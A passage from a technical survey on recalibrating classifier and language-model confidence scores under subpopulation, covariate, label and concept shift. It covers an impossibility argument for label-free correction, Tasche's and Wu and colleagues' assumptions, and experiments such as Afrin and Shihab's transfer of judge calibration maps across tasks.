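| CivilComments (toxic comments, accuracy across demographic groups) | 63.7 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 80.4 |

Only CivilComments is a subpopulation shift, and ordinary pooled calibration produced most of the gain there. Accounting for the separate groups added two or three points, but it added nothing with another training method, invariant risk minimisation. The experiments measured accuracy on the target, not calibration. A map can raise accuracy just by changing which scores are above 0.5, so the results don't show that the probabilities were right in the unseen hospital or region.

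The robust objective also has a weakness, because total squared error includes noise that no map can remove. Suppose every case in groups A and B has a score of 0.8, but the true rates are 0.9 for A and 0.6 for B. B's squared error is at least 0.24 whatever the map does, while A's is only 0.18 even if the map outputs 0.6. The worst-case squared error is therefore lowest at an output of 0.6, which is 0.3 below A's true rate. An output of 0.75 would minimize the worst miscalibration.

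### New groups, small groups and changes within a group

A group absent from the source is a case of missing support, so we can't use source data to measure how reliable the model is on it. If many known groups share a reliability function, it is more plausible that a new group shares it too, but nobody has proved that it must, except in special models like Wald and colleagues'.

The guarantees still hold for small groups, but they are weaker. When the weight is a function $h$ from the class divided by its source average, Ye and Li's bound on the target error is $\alpha / \mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}[h(X)]$, where $\alpha$ is the tolerance. For a group that makes up 5% of the source, a tolerance of 0.01 allows a target error of up to 0.20. The number of labelled cases Ye and Li require grows as $1/\alpha^2$, so halving the tolerance takes about four times as many.

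The procedure can also overfit. With 20 non-overlapping groups of equal size, ten predicted values and 2,000 labelled answers, each cell (one group at one predicted value) holds ten answers on average. If the true rate in a cell of that size is 0.8, the estimate has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. Detommaso and colleagues reduce this problem by making the cells larger: they apply one correction to all the predictions in a group that are above or below a given value. Ye and Li stop the corrections early, usually at a point chosen by cross-validation. In their simulations, using more groups and finer ranges of predictions improved calibration but slightly increased the squared error when the cells got small.

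Changes within a group are harder to notice. In the health surveys, 37% of white respondents in the source died within 15 years, compared with 19% in the target, so the people in that group were clearly different, probably in age among other things. A separate map for each ethnic group would have failed there for the same reason that a single map fails on a new mix of groups. Finer groups help if their makeup stays the same, but each has fewer labels. If $P(Y \mid X)$ itself changes, no weighting of inputs can represent the shift, so Wu and colleagues extend multicalibration to groups defined by both inputs and outcomes.

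## Concept shift, where the same input gets a different outcome

Every correction so far assumes that $P(Y \mid X)$, $P(X \mid Y)$ or the behaviour of each group stays fixed between source and target. Under concept shift, we can't rely on any of these assumptions. A model can receive the same question, give the same answer with the same confidence, and be right less often than before.

### Facts, places and grading rules

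Facts change after a model has finished training. Suppose that a model is right on 90% of the answers it scores at 0.9, and that a fifth of those answers are about things that change, such as who holds an office. If elections then replace half of the people it named correctly, the true rate at that score becomes

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.45 = 0.81.$$

The model, prompts and scores stay the same, so unlabelled logs look normal. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) excludes claims whose truth changes over time and limits its conclusions to particular model versions and evaluation dates.

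The correct answer can also depend on where the user is, as it does when they ask whether they can turn right at a red light. *SituatedQA* (2021) defines the answer to a question relative to a context, which is either a date or a geopolitical entity, so the same wording can have several correct answers. If the prompt leaves out the country, the country is a missing variable, and Wu and colleagues name missing variables as one reason concept shift is so common in tabular data.

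Grading rules differ even within one study. Afrin and Shihab count a maths answer as correct if its last number matches the reference, a program if it passes its unit tests, and a short answer about a passage if it contains the reference or overlaps with it enough. They also regraded the summaries after lowering and raising the word-overlap cut-off by a quarter, so the same summary could pass at one cut-off and fail at another.

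Adding the date, country or cut-off to the input turns each of these cases into covariate shift, but that helps only if the source contains the target's contexts. A company can collect labelled questions from both Britain and the United States, record the country, and fit a map for each. Labelled questions from next year don't exist yet, so next year's dates lie outside the source's support. No importance weights exist for those dates, and treating the change as covariate shift doesn't make it easier to correct.

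### Changes that cancel out

A calibration map depends only on how often the model is right at each score, so it can stay correct when $P(Y \mid X)$ changes. Suppose again that inputs A and B both score 0.7 and are equally common, and that the model is right on 90% of A and 50% of B. A new grading rule changes these rates to 60% and 80%. The average is still 70%, so the map is still correct. Separate maps for A and B would have handled a change in their mix, but after this change both would be wrong by 30 points.

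Exact cancellation is harder at high confidence. At a given score, let $u$ be the share of right answers that become wrong and $v$ the share of wrong answers that become right. If the mix of inputs at that score stays the same,

$$r_{\text{target}}(s) = r_{\text{source}}(s) - u\,r_{\text{source}}(s) + v\,\big(1 - r_{\text{source}}(s)\big).$$

The two effects cancel at a true rate of 0.5 when $u = v$. At 0.9 there are nine right answers for every wrong one, so $v$ has to be nine times $u$. If 5% of the right answers go out of date, 45% of the wrong ones would have to become right to offset that. This seems unlikely when facts change, so the main effect of changed facts is probably to make high confidences too high.

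Careless grading has a similar effect. If graders on the target reverse one verdict in ten at random, then $u = v = 0.1$. A true rate of 0.9 falls to 0.82, a true rate of 0.1 rises to 0.18, and a true rate of 0.5 doesn't change.

### Why no method can guarantee a repair

Some concept shifts are harmless and others aren't, and unlabelled data can't in general tell them apart. The argument has four steps:

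1. The only data available to the method are labelled source cases and unlabelled target cases.
2. Two targets can agree on all of these data and still differ in $P(Y \mid X)$.
3. The method must therefore return the same map for both.
4. That map is wrong on at least one of them.

Afrin and Shihab prove this with a minimal example in which every target case has the same input and the same score. Each case has outcome 1 with probability 1/4 on one possible target (the low target) and 3/4 on another (the high target). The source data and the unlabelled target data are identical for both targets, so the method returns the same number $q$ for each. Its calibration error is $|q - \tfrac14|$ on the low target and $|q - \tfrac34|$ on the high one. These errors add up to at least $\tfrac12$, the distance between the two rates, so the larger one is at least $\tfrac14$.

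The proof doesn't depend on having only one input. Take any collection of target inputs, and let every input have a true rate of 1/4 on the low target and 3/4 on the high one. For any map $g$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big|g(S) - \tfrac14\big| + \mathbb{E}\big|g(S) - \tfrac34\big| \ \ge\ \tfrac12,$$

and again one of the two errors is at least 1/4. The rates can also be further apart. With 0 and 1 in place of 1/4 and 3/4, the same reasoning gives an error of at least 1/2. A map that outputs 0.5 for everything is never more than 1/2 off, whatever the target. So without further assumptions, the best guarantee that any method can give is one that a constant already gives without any data.

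### Objections to the argument

More unlabelled data cannot distinguish two targets that have the same inputs but different outcomes. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) shows how this affects *prediction sets*, even with unlimited unlabelled data and full knowledge of the source distribution. A prediction set contains several possible answers and is guaranteed to include the right one at a stated rate, in this case for each class separately. The paper constructs two targets with the same inputs, some of which belong to a particular class on only one target. A method that meets the stated rate on both targets has to include that class often enough for those inputs, which makes its sets needlessly large on the target where the inputs don't belong to the class.

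People often know about changes that the data don't show. If a company changes its grading rule and has kept the old answers, it can regrade them under the new rule and refit the map without collecting any target answers. If a fact changes, it can update the answer key. Both remedies require someone to know what changed. *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping* (2026) describes a medical case in which the target's annotation standard could not represent one class of tumour. The procedures it tested, including a descendant of the EM method for label shift, did not detect this from the unlabelled data, so the correction had to come from the patient cohort's documentation.

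Paired inputs are another source of extra knowledge. *Conformal Calibration Transfer* (Doula, 2026) considers the case where a sensor is replaced and unlabelled readings of the same scenes are available from both the old sensor and the new one. Each pair shares a true label, so a learned translation from old readings to new ones can carry the old labels across. The translation is imperfect, and Doula checks for the remaining mismatch with a measure of the model's uncertainty that needs no labels. The guarantee assumes that the mismatch in the true labels' scores is no larger than the mismatch in this measure, up to a tolerance. This assumption can be reasonable, but confirming it would require labels.

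In practice, changed facts come close to producing two targets with the same inputs but different outcomes. Users could easily ask the same questions in the week before an election and the week after it. They may mention the new president in their later prompts, in which case the unlabelled data do differ. But using those mentions to estimate the share of answers that are now wrong requires an assumption about how the two are related.

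One can rule out rates as far apart as 1/4 and 3/4 by assuming that $P(Y=1 \mid X)$ moves by at most a small $\varepsilon$ for any input, and that the mix of inputs at each score stays the same. The true rate at each score then also moves by at most $\varepsilon$, so a map that was correct on the source is off by at most $\varepsilon$. No other method can guarantee a smaller error, because the rate could have moved up or down by $\varepsilon$ and unlabelled data wouldn't show which. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, many users could accept the old map. The guarantee comes from the assumption, and unlabelled data don't strengthen it.

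Randomising doesn't avoid the problem either. If the method draws $q$ at random, it draws from the same distribution on both targets, so the two average errors still add up to at least 1/2. A method could instead output a set of possible answers. Doula shows that if these sets must contain the right answer with probability $1-\alpha$ on every target with the given inputs, their average size in the worst case is at least $1-\alpha$ times the number of classes. On a multiple-choice test with four options and a 90% guarantee, this is 3.6 options. To see why, suppose there are four targets, and a different option is always right in each. The inputs are the same in all four, so the method has to include each option at least 90% of the time.

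A forecaster who gives every case the target's overall share of positives, or *base rate*, is calibrated however uninformative the forecast, as Wu and colleagues note. This is consistent with the claim that every map is wrong somewhere, because the base rate is 1/4 on the low target and 3/4 on the high one, and the forecaster doesn't know which applies. The estimators for label shift can't supply the base rate, because they assume that right and wrong answers each keep their old distribution of scores. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (Tasche, 2026) makes the general point that without assumptions about the shift, one can meaningfully predict neither the target's labels nor their distribution.

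### When the base rate is known

Sometimes the base rate is available from another source. A bank may have a forecast of the share of borrowers who will default, and a developer may know a model's published accuracy on a benchmark without having the results for each question. Either can then use the base rate as a constant forecast, but this gives every answer the same confidence, so it doesn't help a user decide which answers to trust.

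Another construction by Afrin and Shihab shows that the base rate does not determine the rest of the map. The score is 1/4 or 3/4, each for half of the cases, and is calibrated on the source. One target is identical to the source, while the other swaps the true rates, so that cases scored 1/4 have a true rate of 3/4 and vice versa. Both targets have a base rate of 1/2 and the same distribution of scores, but the calibration error of the source map is 0 on the first and 1/2 on the second. Adding the errors on the two targets, as before, shows that any map that gives the two scores different outputs has an error of at least 1/4 on one of them. A map that always outputs 1/2 is calibrated on both, but its Brier score is 0.25, compared with 0.1875 for the correct map on either target. When Afrin and Shihab simulated such a reversal with scores from real models, even exact importance weights left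 the Brier score unchanged at 0.314.

A full reversal requires wrong answers to score higher than right ones, and most people would be happy to assume that away. That still leaves many maps. If scores of 0.2 and 0.8 are equally common on the target and the base rate is 0.4, the true rates could be 0.1 and 0.7, or 0.3 and 0.5, or any other pair that averages 0.4. Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, makes this the starting point for a comparison of assumptions that do pick out one map. Three of them form a ladder:

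| Assumption | Change in $P(Y=1 \mid X)$ | What determines the change |
|---|---|---|
| Label shift | a constant added to the log-odds | the old and new base rates |
| Factorizable joint shift | a constant added to the log-odds | the new base rate and the target's inputs |
| Covariate shift with posterior drift | any strictly increasing function | the new base rate, a family of curves and a further condition |

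### Label shift followed by covariate shift

He and colleagues proposed *factorizable joint shift* in 2021 for cases where both the inputs and the outcomes have changed in frequency. The probability of each pair $(x, y)$ changes by a factor $a(x)\,b(y)$, with one part for the input and one for the outcome. Tasche shows that this is the same as a label shift followed by a covariate shift, or the other way round. To find the effect on the probabilities, divide the target probability of $(x, 1)$ by that of $(x, 0)$. The factor $a(x)$ cancels, which leaves

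$$\text{logit}\,P_{\text{target}}(Y=1 \mid x) = \text{logit}\,P_{\text{source}}(Y=1 \mid x) + c, \qquad c = \ln\frac{b(1)}{b(0)}.$$

This looks like the prior correction for label shift, but $c$ no longer equals the difference between the log-odds of the two base rates, because the covariate shift also changes the base rate.

The classifier from the discussion of label shift gives calibrated scores of 0.8 and 0.2, which are equally common on a source where half the cases are positive. A label shift to 20% positive lowers the true rates at those scores to 0.50 and 0.06. If inputs with a score of 0.8 instead grow to 80% of the target, and the score is sufficient, the true rates stay at 0.8 and 0.2 and the base rate rises to 68%.

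Assuming label shift alone gives an estimated base rate of 100%, because the classifier flags 80% of the target's cases, as it would if every case were positive. Both corrected confidences are then 1. Using the true base rate of 41% reduces the error but does not remove it. The prior correction then gives 0.74 and 0.15, which average 0.62 over the target instead of 0.41. Under factorizable joint shift, the correction uses the constant $c$ that makes the corrected probabilities average 0.41. Only one value does this, because raising $c$ raises every probability. That value is $-1.39$, and it gives the correct rates of 0.50 and 0.06.

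Without the base rate, factorizable joint shift doesn't determine the target distribution, since many pairs of a label shift and a covariate shift produce the same input distribution. Tasche's *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) suggests either obtaining the base rate from an external source or fixing the unknown constants by assumption. The natural choice of constants gives the label shift equations. The formula also applies to $P(Y=1 \mid X)$, so it applies to a map of the score only if the score is sufficient. Otherwise the map also depends on the mix of inputs at each score, as it does under covariate shift.

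### When only the ranking survives

A weaker assumption comes from *A Generalized Neyman-Pearson Criterion for Optimal Domain Adaptation* (2018), in which Scott introduced *covariate shift with posterior drift*. The distribution of inputs may change freely, and $P(Y=1 \mid X)$ changes through a strictly increasing function $T$:

$$P_{\text{target}}(Y=1 \mid x) = T\big(P_{\text{source}}(Y=1 \mid x)\big).$$

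Scott's assumption is that if one input was more likely than another to have outcome 1 before the shift, it still is afterward. Covariate shift, label shift and factorizable joint shift are special cases. So is random carelessness in grading, as long as graders reverse fewer than half of their verdicts. Scott's motivation was noise in the labels. The assumption is also plausible when graders become uniformly stricter. It doesn't fit an election, which makes some answers wrong but doesn't affect others that were equally likely to be right beforehand.

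The base rate gives one equation for $T$, which could have any increasing shape. Tasche restricts $T$ to curves with two parameters, such as $T(u) = \sigma(a\,\text{logit}(u) + b)$, and adds a second equation by requiring the AUROC on the target to equal the AUROC on the source. The target's AUROC can be calculated without labels by assuming the corrected probabilities are accurate, so that 100 cases with a corrected probability of 0.3 count as 30 positives and 70 negatives.

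His worked example uses a score with 17 values, like a credit rating agency's scale. In the source data, 1% of cases are positive and the AUROC is 0.80. In the target data, 5% of cases are positive, and the score distribution is deliberately very different. The last column of the table gives the average square root of the corrected probabilities, as a stand-in for the curved formulas that turn default probabilities into a bank's required capital.

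| Assumption | Average probability | Implied AUROC | Average square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every probability multiplied by the same number, up to a maximum of 1 | 0.050 | 0.950 | 0.132 |
| Label shift | 0.060 | 0.930 | 0.160 |
| Factorizable joint shift | 0.050 | 0.932 | 0.142 |
| Posterior drift, logistic curve in the probability | 0.050 | 0.802 | 0.179 |
| Posterior drift, logistic curve in the log-odds | 0.050 | 0.803 | 0.192 |

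The label-shift row misses the known base rate because no mixture of the source's positives and negatives would produce the target's distribution of scores. This at least shows that the label-shift assumption is false here. The other rows match the base rate almost exactly, and the data don't favour any of them over the others. The square-root figure in the last row is 45% higher than in the first. The last two rows have the same base rate and AUROC but still differ by 7%, so those two numbers don't determine the map either.

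Tasche prefers maps that preserve the AUROC, because a change in the base rate alone doesn't affect it and because these maps give a bank more cautious figures. But such a map may not exist. In the example with a base rate of 41%, no map of the two scores gives an AUROC above 0.67, so none can preserve the source's 0.80. The assumption that the AUROC stays constant also looks doubtful for language models. In Afrin and Shihab's main experiment, the AUROC changed between source and target tasks by 0.117 on average, and by more than 0.25 in about a tenth of cases. Some of this is noise, since each test had only 24 items, but a method that relies on a constant AUROC would need better evidence that it stays constant.

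### Learning from several sources

Labelled data from several sources can show which relations tend to hold when conditions change. A score that is calibrated in every hospital so far has passed a test that most scores fail. Wu and colleagues work out which new targets this covers. Their extended multicalibration uses weights $h(x, y)$ that depend on the outcome as well as the input, and requires

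$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\big[h(X,Y)\,(Y - p(X)) \,\big|\, p(X)=v\big] = 0.$$

If $h$ is the ratio of target to source probability for each pair $(x,y)$, this condition implies that $p$ is calibrated on that target, even if $P(Y \mid X)$ has changed. When the condition holds only approximately, with a mean squared violation of at most $\alpha$, applying a further map to $p$ could lower the squared error on the target by at most $2\sqrt{\alpha}$. The guarantee covers exactly the targets whose ratios one has included, so the remaining problem is choosing which ratios to include.

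With several sources, Wu and colleagues take the ratios from the sources. The condition is linear in $h$, so it then also holds for every target that is a weighted sum of the sources. Some weights can be negative, provided that the result is a proper distribution. Suppose that inputs A and B are equally common and both score 0.7. The model's accuracy on A and B is 90% and 50% in the first source, and 80% and 60% in the second, so the true rate at this score is 0.7 in both. Repeating the change from the first source to the second gives a target with 70% accuracy on each input, where the map is still correct. But on a target with 90% on A and 60% on B, the true rate is 0.75. From the first source to the second, accuracy falls on A by as much as it rises on B. This target breaks that pattern, and data from the two sources could not have ruled it out.

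Including every possible weight also fails to protect a map. Let $h(x,y) = y$, which keeps only the positives, and suppose that $p$ is calibrated on the source. Since $Y^2 = Y$, the condition becomes $v(1-v) = 0$, so $p$ can only predict 0 or 1. A predictor that stays calibrated under every joint shift must therefore be perfect, and a perfect predictor doesn't need a calibration map.

Their experiments suggest that real targets vary only partly in the ways the sources did. In predicting incomes for new occupations, their method had a root mean squared error of 0.428, against 0.487 for ordinary training and 0.332 for a model trained on data from the target. In estimating poverty from satellite images of new countries, the worse of the urban and rural correlations was 0.50 for their method, 0.48 for ordinary training and 0.71 for a model trained on target data. In both cases, training on target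 labels improved accuracy more than making better use of the sources did. The outcomes are numerical and the measures are of accuracy, so these figures give little direct evidence about calibration.

### What the argument leaves possible

The impossibility result rules out only a guarantee that a map will be calibrated on every target when there are no target labels and no assumption about how the target relates to the source. A particular map may still be calibrated by luck, if the relationship between inputs and outcomes hasn't changed or if the changes cancel out. The result is also compatible with the corrections for covariate, label and subpopulation shift, because those corrections assume that part of the distribution stays fixed. Han and colleagues describe such assumptions as shrinking the set of targets that fit the data. Doula adds that choosing a different method only replaces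 one assumption with another.

A few target labels can distinguish between possible targets when unlimited unlabelled data can't. In Afrin and Shihab's proof, checking whether most of nine labels are positive is enough to tell the low target from the high one with less than a 5% chance of error, because there are only two candidates. Without those candidates, estimating the true rate at a single score to within ten percentage points takes about 100 labels at that score. Assumptions and labels can therefore partly replace each other. Assuming that $T$ has only one or two parameters lets labels at every score contribute to the same estimate, so temperature scaling can use as few as the sixteen target labels that Afrin and Shihab gave it.

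Prediction sets need more labels to reach their target coverage for each class without such an assumption. If the sets for a four-option test must cover each option 90% of the time, and the whole procedure must succeed with 95% confidence, Han and colleagues' procedure needs at least 49 labelled cases for each correct option before it can leave that option out of any set. Halving the permitted error in the thresholds takes about four times as many labels.

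## Experiments in which the correction does or does not match the shift

To test a correction, researchers need a target whose outcomes they know but hide from the method. Some create the shift by resampling data or drawing new outcomes, so they know exactly what stayed fixed between source and target. Others apply a calibration map fitted on one real dataset to another, which is closer to how people use these maps, but then they don't know exactly what changed. Results on constructed shifts mostly agree with the theory. Corrections that need no target labels have done much less well between real language-model tasks.

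### Three problems with the same solution

Moreo compares calibration methods with methods for two related problems. *Quantification* means estimating the share of positives in an unlabelled set, as the confusion-matrix and EM methods do. *Accuracy prediction* means estimating how often a classifier is right on an unlabelled set. He proves that, with two outcomes, a perfect method (an *oracle*) for any one of the three problems would solve the other two.

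Suppose we have a quantification oracle, which gives the exact share of positives in any set of cases. Applying it to the target cases with a score of 0.8 gives $r_{\text{target}}(0.8)$, and repeating this at every score gives the ideal calibration map. Conversely, averaging perfectly calibrated probabilities over the target gives the share of positives.

An accuracy oracle also gives the share of positives if we split the target cases by the classifier's predictions. Among cases the classifier flags as positive, accuracy equals the share of positives, and among the rest it equals one minus the share of positives in that group. In the running example for label shift, the classifier flags 32% of target cases and is right on 50% of those and 94% of the others, so the overall share of positives is $0.32 \times 0.50 + 0.68 \times 0.06 \approx 0.20$, which is the correct value.

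Getting accuracy from a calibration oracle requires calibrating the flagged and unflagged cases separately. A constant forecast of 0.2 is calibrated on this target as a whole, but it implies that only 20% of the flagged cases are positive.

Without assumptions about the shift, no method can guarantee calibration from unlabelled target data. The other two problems are equivalent to calibration, so no method can guarantee a solution to them either. For a language model, the share of positives is its accuracy, so finding the calibration map means predicting accuracy at each score.

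A correct average over the target doesn't guarantee valid probabilities for individual scores, as Moreo's PacCal method shows. PacCal takes the linear formula that estimates the share of positives from the average score, and applies it to each score separately. In the running example, positives have an average score of 0.68 and negatives 0.32, so the formula is $(p-0.32)/(0.68-0.32)$. It turns 0.8 into 1.33 and 0.2 into $-0.33$. These values average exactly 0.20 over the target, but neither can be a probability. Moreo passes them through a logistic function, which brings them between 0 and 1 but loses the correct average.

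His other new method, DMCal, avoids this. It divides the scores into bins and finds the mixture of source positives and source negatives that best matches the target's scores. The share of positives in each bin of that mixture becomes the new confidence. DMCal thus applies the prior correction for label shift to a binned source map.

### Methods under their own shift and under the other

To study covariate shift, Moreo used film reviews from IMDb and Rotten Tomatoes and business reviews from Yelp. He trained three language-model classifiers (BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa) to tell positive reviews from negative ones in one dataset, then tested them on sets of 250 reviews with an increasing share from another dataset. He used six source-target pairs, three classifiers and 100 mixtures, which gave 1,800 test sets. To measure calibration error, he squared the gap in each bin and multiplied the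 average by 100, so a classifier that is off by ten percentage points in every bin has an error of 1.

None of the four dedicated calibrators Moreo tested had a better average rank than ordinary Platt scaling fitted on the source. Two of them, TransCal and Park and colleagues' CPCS, use importance weights. Both beat Platt scaling when the source was Yelp and the target was film reviews, which Moreo considers the larger shifts. LaSCal, which assumes label shift, tended to do poorly on the same pairs. Matching the method to the shift therefore helped where the shift was large, but not enough to put either method ahead of Platt scaling in the overall ranking.

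Three methods adapted from the other two problems ranked best. One of them averages the classifier's own probabilities within each of five bins, which smooths the scores but otherwise barely changes them. Its success suggests that the scores needed little correction on many of these test sets.

The datasets also contain equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, so a label-shift correction should change almost nothing. The EM variants performed worse than the other methods here, most likely because they treated a change in subject matter as a change in the share of positive reviews.

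To simulate label shift, Moreo resampled ten tabular datasets so that the share of positives in each test set was a random number between 0 and 1. The table gives some of the resulting calibration errors, with the average over the ten datasets in the first row.

| Classifier and data | Platt on source | CPCS | TransCal | LaSCal | EM | DMCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, all ten | 3.9 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
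| Naive Bayes, "ctg.2" | 14.1 | 2.6 | 4.0 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 4.2 |
| Naive Bayes, "yeast" | 11.8 | 7.7 | 35.0 | 11.4 | 35.1 | 35.0 |

With logistic regression, whose probabilities are usually fairly well calibrated, the three label-shift methods did best, and EM cut Platt scaling's error to about a quarter. LaSCal was the best dedicated calibrator overall.

Naive Bayes often gives probabilities very close to 0 or 1. On the yeast data, EM and DMCal had an error of 35, or a typical gap of almost 60 percentage points. This is probably because no prior correction can change a score of exactly 0 or 1, and DMCal also fixes the ends of its map at those values. The test was constructed so that label shift held, so assuming the correct type of shift was not enough to correct these scores.

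### Language models as judges

Afrin and Shihab ran the most direct test of these corrections on language models. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, answered 40 questions in each of eight domains:

- maths word problems (GSM8K)
- multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU)
- questions about a passage (SQuAD)
- yes/no questions (BoolQ)
- yes/no questions that take several steps of reasoning (StrategyQA)
- summaries of conversations (SAMSum)
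- programming tasks (HumanEval)
- questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA)

Another language model, the judge, then compared each answer with a reference and wrote a confidence score. If the judge wrote no number, the score became 0.5.

One transfer consists of a judge, a source domain and a different target domain. Afrin and Shihab fitted each map on 24 source questions and tested it on 24 target questions. They kept the other 16 target questions as a small labelled sample for methods allowed to use target labels. Eight judges with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters gave 448 transfers, four newer judges with 7 to 9 billion gave 224, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) gave 56. Repeating the main experiment with answers from Llama-3.2-1B added 448, for a total of 1,176.

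### Shifts with a known answer

A correction can fail on real data because its assumption is false or because its code is wrong. To distinguish these causes, Afrin and Shihab also built shifts from their judges' scores. For three of these shifts, they estimated each judge's reliability function from all its records and drew new outcomes from that function. Each source sample had 200 items and each target had 2,000. The table shows the average Brier score on the target, where "exact" means that the method received the true weights or class proportions.

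| Constructed shift | Plain Platt | Estimated correction | Exact correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate, mild: low scores become more common | 0.232 | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Covariate, strong: high scores common on the source, low ones on the target | 0.324 | 0.256 | 0.257 |
| Label: 25 points fewer correct answers | 0.233 | 0.214 | 0.173 |
| Concept: the true rate at each score goes from $r$ to $1-r$ | 0.314 | 0.313 | 0.314 |

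The estimated correction is EM in the label-shift row and importance weighting in the others. Each correction helps under the shift it assumes, unless the shift is so mild that the uncorrected map already works well enough. EM achieves about a third of the improvement that the true class proportions would give. Importance weighting has no effect on the reversal in the last row.

The strong covariate shift experiment uses an artificial curve in which answers scored below the median are correct 75% of the time and those above it only 25%. The Platt maps in this study are not allowed to slope downwards, so the best one is flat. When fitted on the source, where high scores dominate, the flat map is too low for the target, and weighting raises it. Even the weighted map does slightly worse than always answering 0.5, which scores 0.25.

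In both covariate rows the score is sufficient, so weighting can only correct the misfit of an inflexible map. Unlike the case of inputs A and B, neither row changes the mix of inputs that share a score. The experiment therefore shows that the weighting code works, but not that weighting could handle a change in that mix, which probably happens between real tasks.

### From one real task to another

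The raw scores had an average Brier score of 0.414 across the 448 main transfers. The table shows how each method changed that average. The last column gives the share of transfers in which the method made the Brier score worse.

| Method | Labels used | Brier score | Change (95% interval) | Made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 24 source | 0.267 | −0.147 (−0.231 to −0.081) | 13% |
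| Platt scaling | 24 source | 0.362 | −0.052 (−0.149 to +0.005) | 34% |
| Platt with importance weights | 24 source | 0.362 | −0.052 (−0.153 to +0.007) | 34% |
| Platt with label-shift correction (EM) | 24 source | 0.437 | +0.023 (−0.050 to +0.088) | 49% |
| Temperature scaling on all other domains | 168 from seven domains | 0.251 | −0.163 (−0.245 to −0.090) | 17% |
| Platt scaling on the target | 16 target | 0.278 | −0.136 (−0.227 to −0.056) | 12% |
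| Temperature scaling on the target | 16 target | 0.243 | −0.171 (−0.254 to −0.097) | 9% |

Importance weighting changed nothing, and the label-shift correction raised the Brier score of the Platt map it started from by 0.075. The label-shift correction was also the only method that did worse than the raw scores on average, though the difference is small enough to be chance. It was again the only one with the second set of answers, where it made 59% of the transfers worse.

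Temperature scaling fitted on sixteen target labels did best, both here and on the second set of answers. Its Brier score of 0.243 is barely better than the 0.25 from always predicting 0.5, a baseline Afrin and Shihab didn't include. Most of the improvement for these small judges probably comes from pulling overconfident scores towards the middle, which requires little knowledge of the target. This would also explain why temperature scaling fitted on the seven other domains does almost as well.

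Platt scaling can do much more damage than temperature scaling because its intercept $b$ encodes the source accuracy. A Platt map with a slope near zero assigns every answer a confidence close to the source accuracy. If accuracy is 10% on the source and 70% on the target, the Brier score on the target is $0.7 \times 0.9^2 + 0.3 \times 0.1^2 = 0.57$. Temperature scaling has no intercept, so it can't carry the source accuracy over to the target.

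Platt scaling improved the Brier score by 0.136 when fitted on 16 target labels, but by only 0.052 when fitted on 24 source labels. This suggests that its poor transfer was not due to fitting two parameters on only 24 labels. The labels' origin mattered more than their number, so some part of the relation between score and outcome must have changed between tasks. The 24 test questions per transfer are too few to estimate $r(s)$ at each score, so the design can't show where on the scale the relation changed.

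Stronger judges had better raw scores and gained less from a transferred map. For the four newer open judges, Platt scaling fitted on source data worsened the Brier score from 0.299 to 0.317, while fitting it on sixteen target labels improved it to 0.181. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the transferred map worsened the score from 0.232 to 0.284, while target labels improved it to 0.180 without making any transfer worse. This is only one judge, but 0.180 is well below the 0.25 that a constant prediction of 0.5 would give, so here the target labels did more than reduce overconfidence.

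### Why weighting had nothing to work with

To estimate the weights, Afrin and Shihab trained the usual classifier to tell source questions from target questions by their words and word pairs. In the median transfer it separated the two sets perfectly, as expected, because programming tasks and yes/no questions use different words.

The median effective sample size was 23.9 out of a possible 24, although such a classifier might be expected to produce extreme weights. A value this high normally means that the method is working well, but here it means that every source question looked equally unlike the target. If the classifier gives each source question about a 2% chance of coming from the target, all the weights are tiny but nearly equal. Rescaling them to average 1 makes each weight roughly 1, so the weighted fit becomes the ordinary fit. Checking only the effective sample size would therefore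 miss the complete lack of overlap.

When the covariate is the full input, a change from maths to law is covariate shift, because new questions don't change the answers to old ones. Weighting is still useless, because a set of maths problems contains no case-law questions to give more weight to, so the support condition fails.

Describing the questions more coarsely restores the overlap. Both tasks contain short questions and long ones, for example, so one could weight by length. Suppose that among answers scored 0.8 the model is right on 90% of short maths questions and 50% of long ones, and that both are equally common. The true rate is 0.7. At the same score, three quarters of the law questions are long, so weighting by length gives

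$$0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.75 \times 0.5 = 0.6.$$

But if the model is right on only 50% of short law questions and 30% of long ones, the true rate is $0.25 \times 0.5 + 0.75 \times 0.3 = 0.35$. Weighting moved the estimate in the right direction but not nearly far enough, because a question's length doesn't determine the probability that the answer is right.

A useful description of the questions would have to leave overlap and keep the probability of $Y$ given that description fixed. The full text leaves no overlap, although it keeps $P(Y \mid X)$ fixed. Length leaves plenty of overlap, but $P(Y \mid \text{length})$ changes. The skills a question needs might meet both requirements, provided that the model's success depends on those skills in the same way in every task. Afrin and Shihab tested only words, and they explicitly make no claim about other descriptions.

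Their results don't settle why the label-shift correction failed. They conclude that a change of task isn't label shift, which is plausible, since a judge may well score correct programs differently from correct summaries. But EM had only sixteen unlabelled target scores. Even if all sixteen labels were known, the estimated share of correct answers could be off by about 12 percentage points. In the constructed label shift, where EM helped, the source sample alone had 200 items. And where the Platt map was almost flat, right and wrong answers got nearly the same confidence, which gives EM very little information about the share of correct answers. Small samples and weak scores could therefore explain much of the failure even if the label-shift assumption held.

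### The accuracy gap as a warning

If a model is right 80% of the time on the source and 50% on the target, it seems natural to distrust a map fitted on the source. Afrin and Shihab worked out how much such a gap shows. Let $\pi$ be the accuracy and $\mu$ the map's average output, on source $s$ or target $t$. The average size of the errors is at least the size of the average error, so the calibration error on the target is at least $|\pi_t - \mu_t|$. Comparing with the source gives

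$$\text{error}_t \;\ge\; |\pi_t-\pi_s| - |\mu_t-\mu_s| - |\pi_s-\mu_s|.$$

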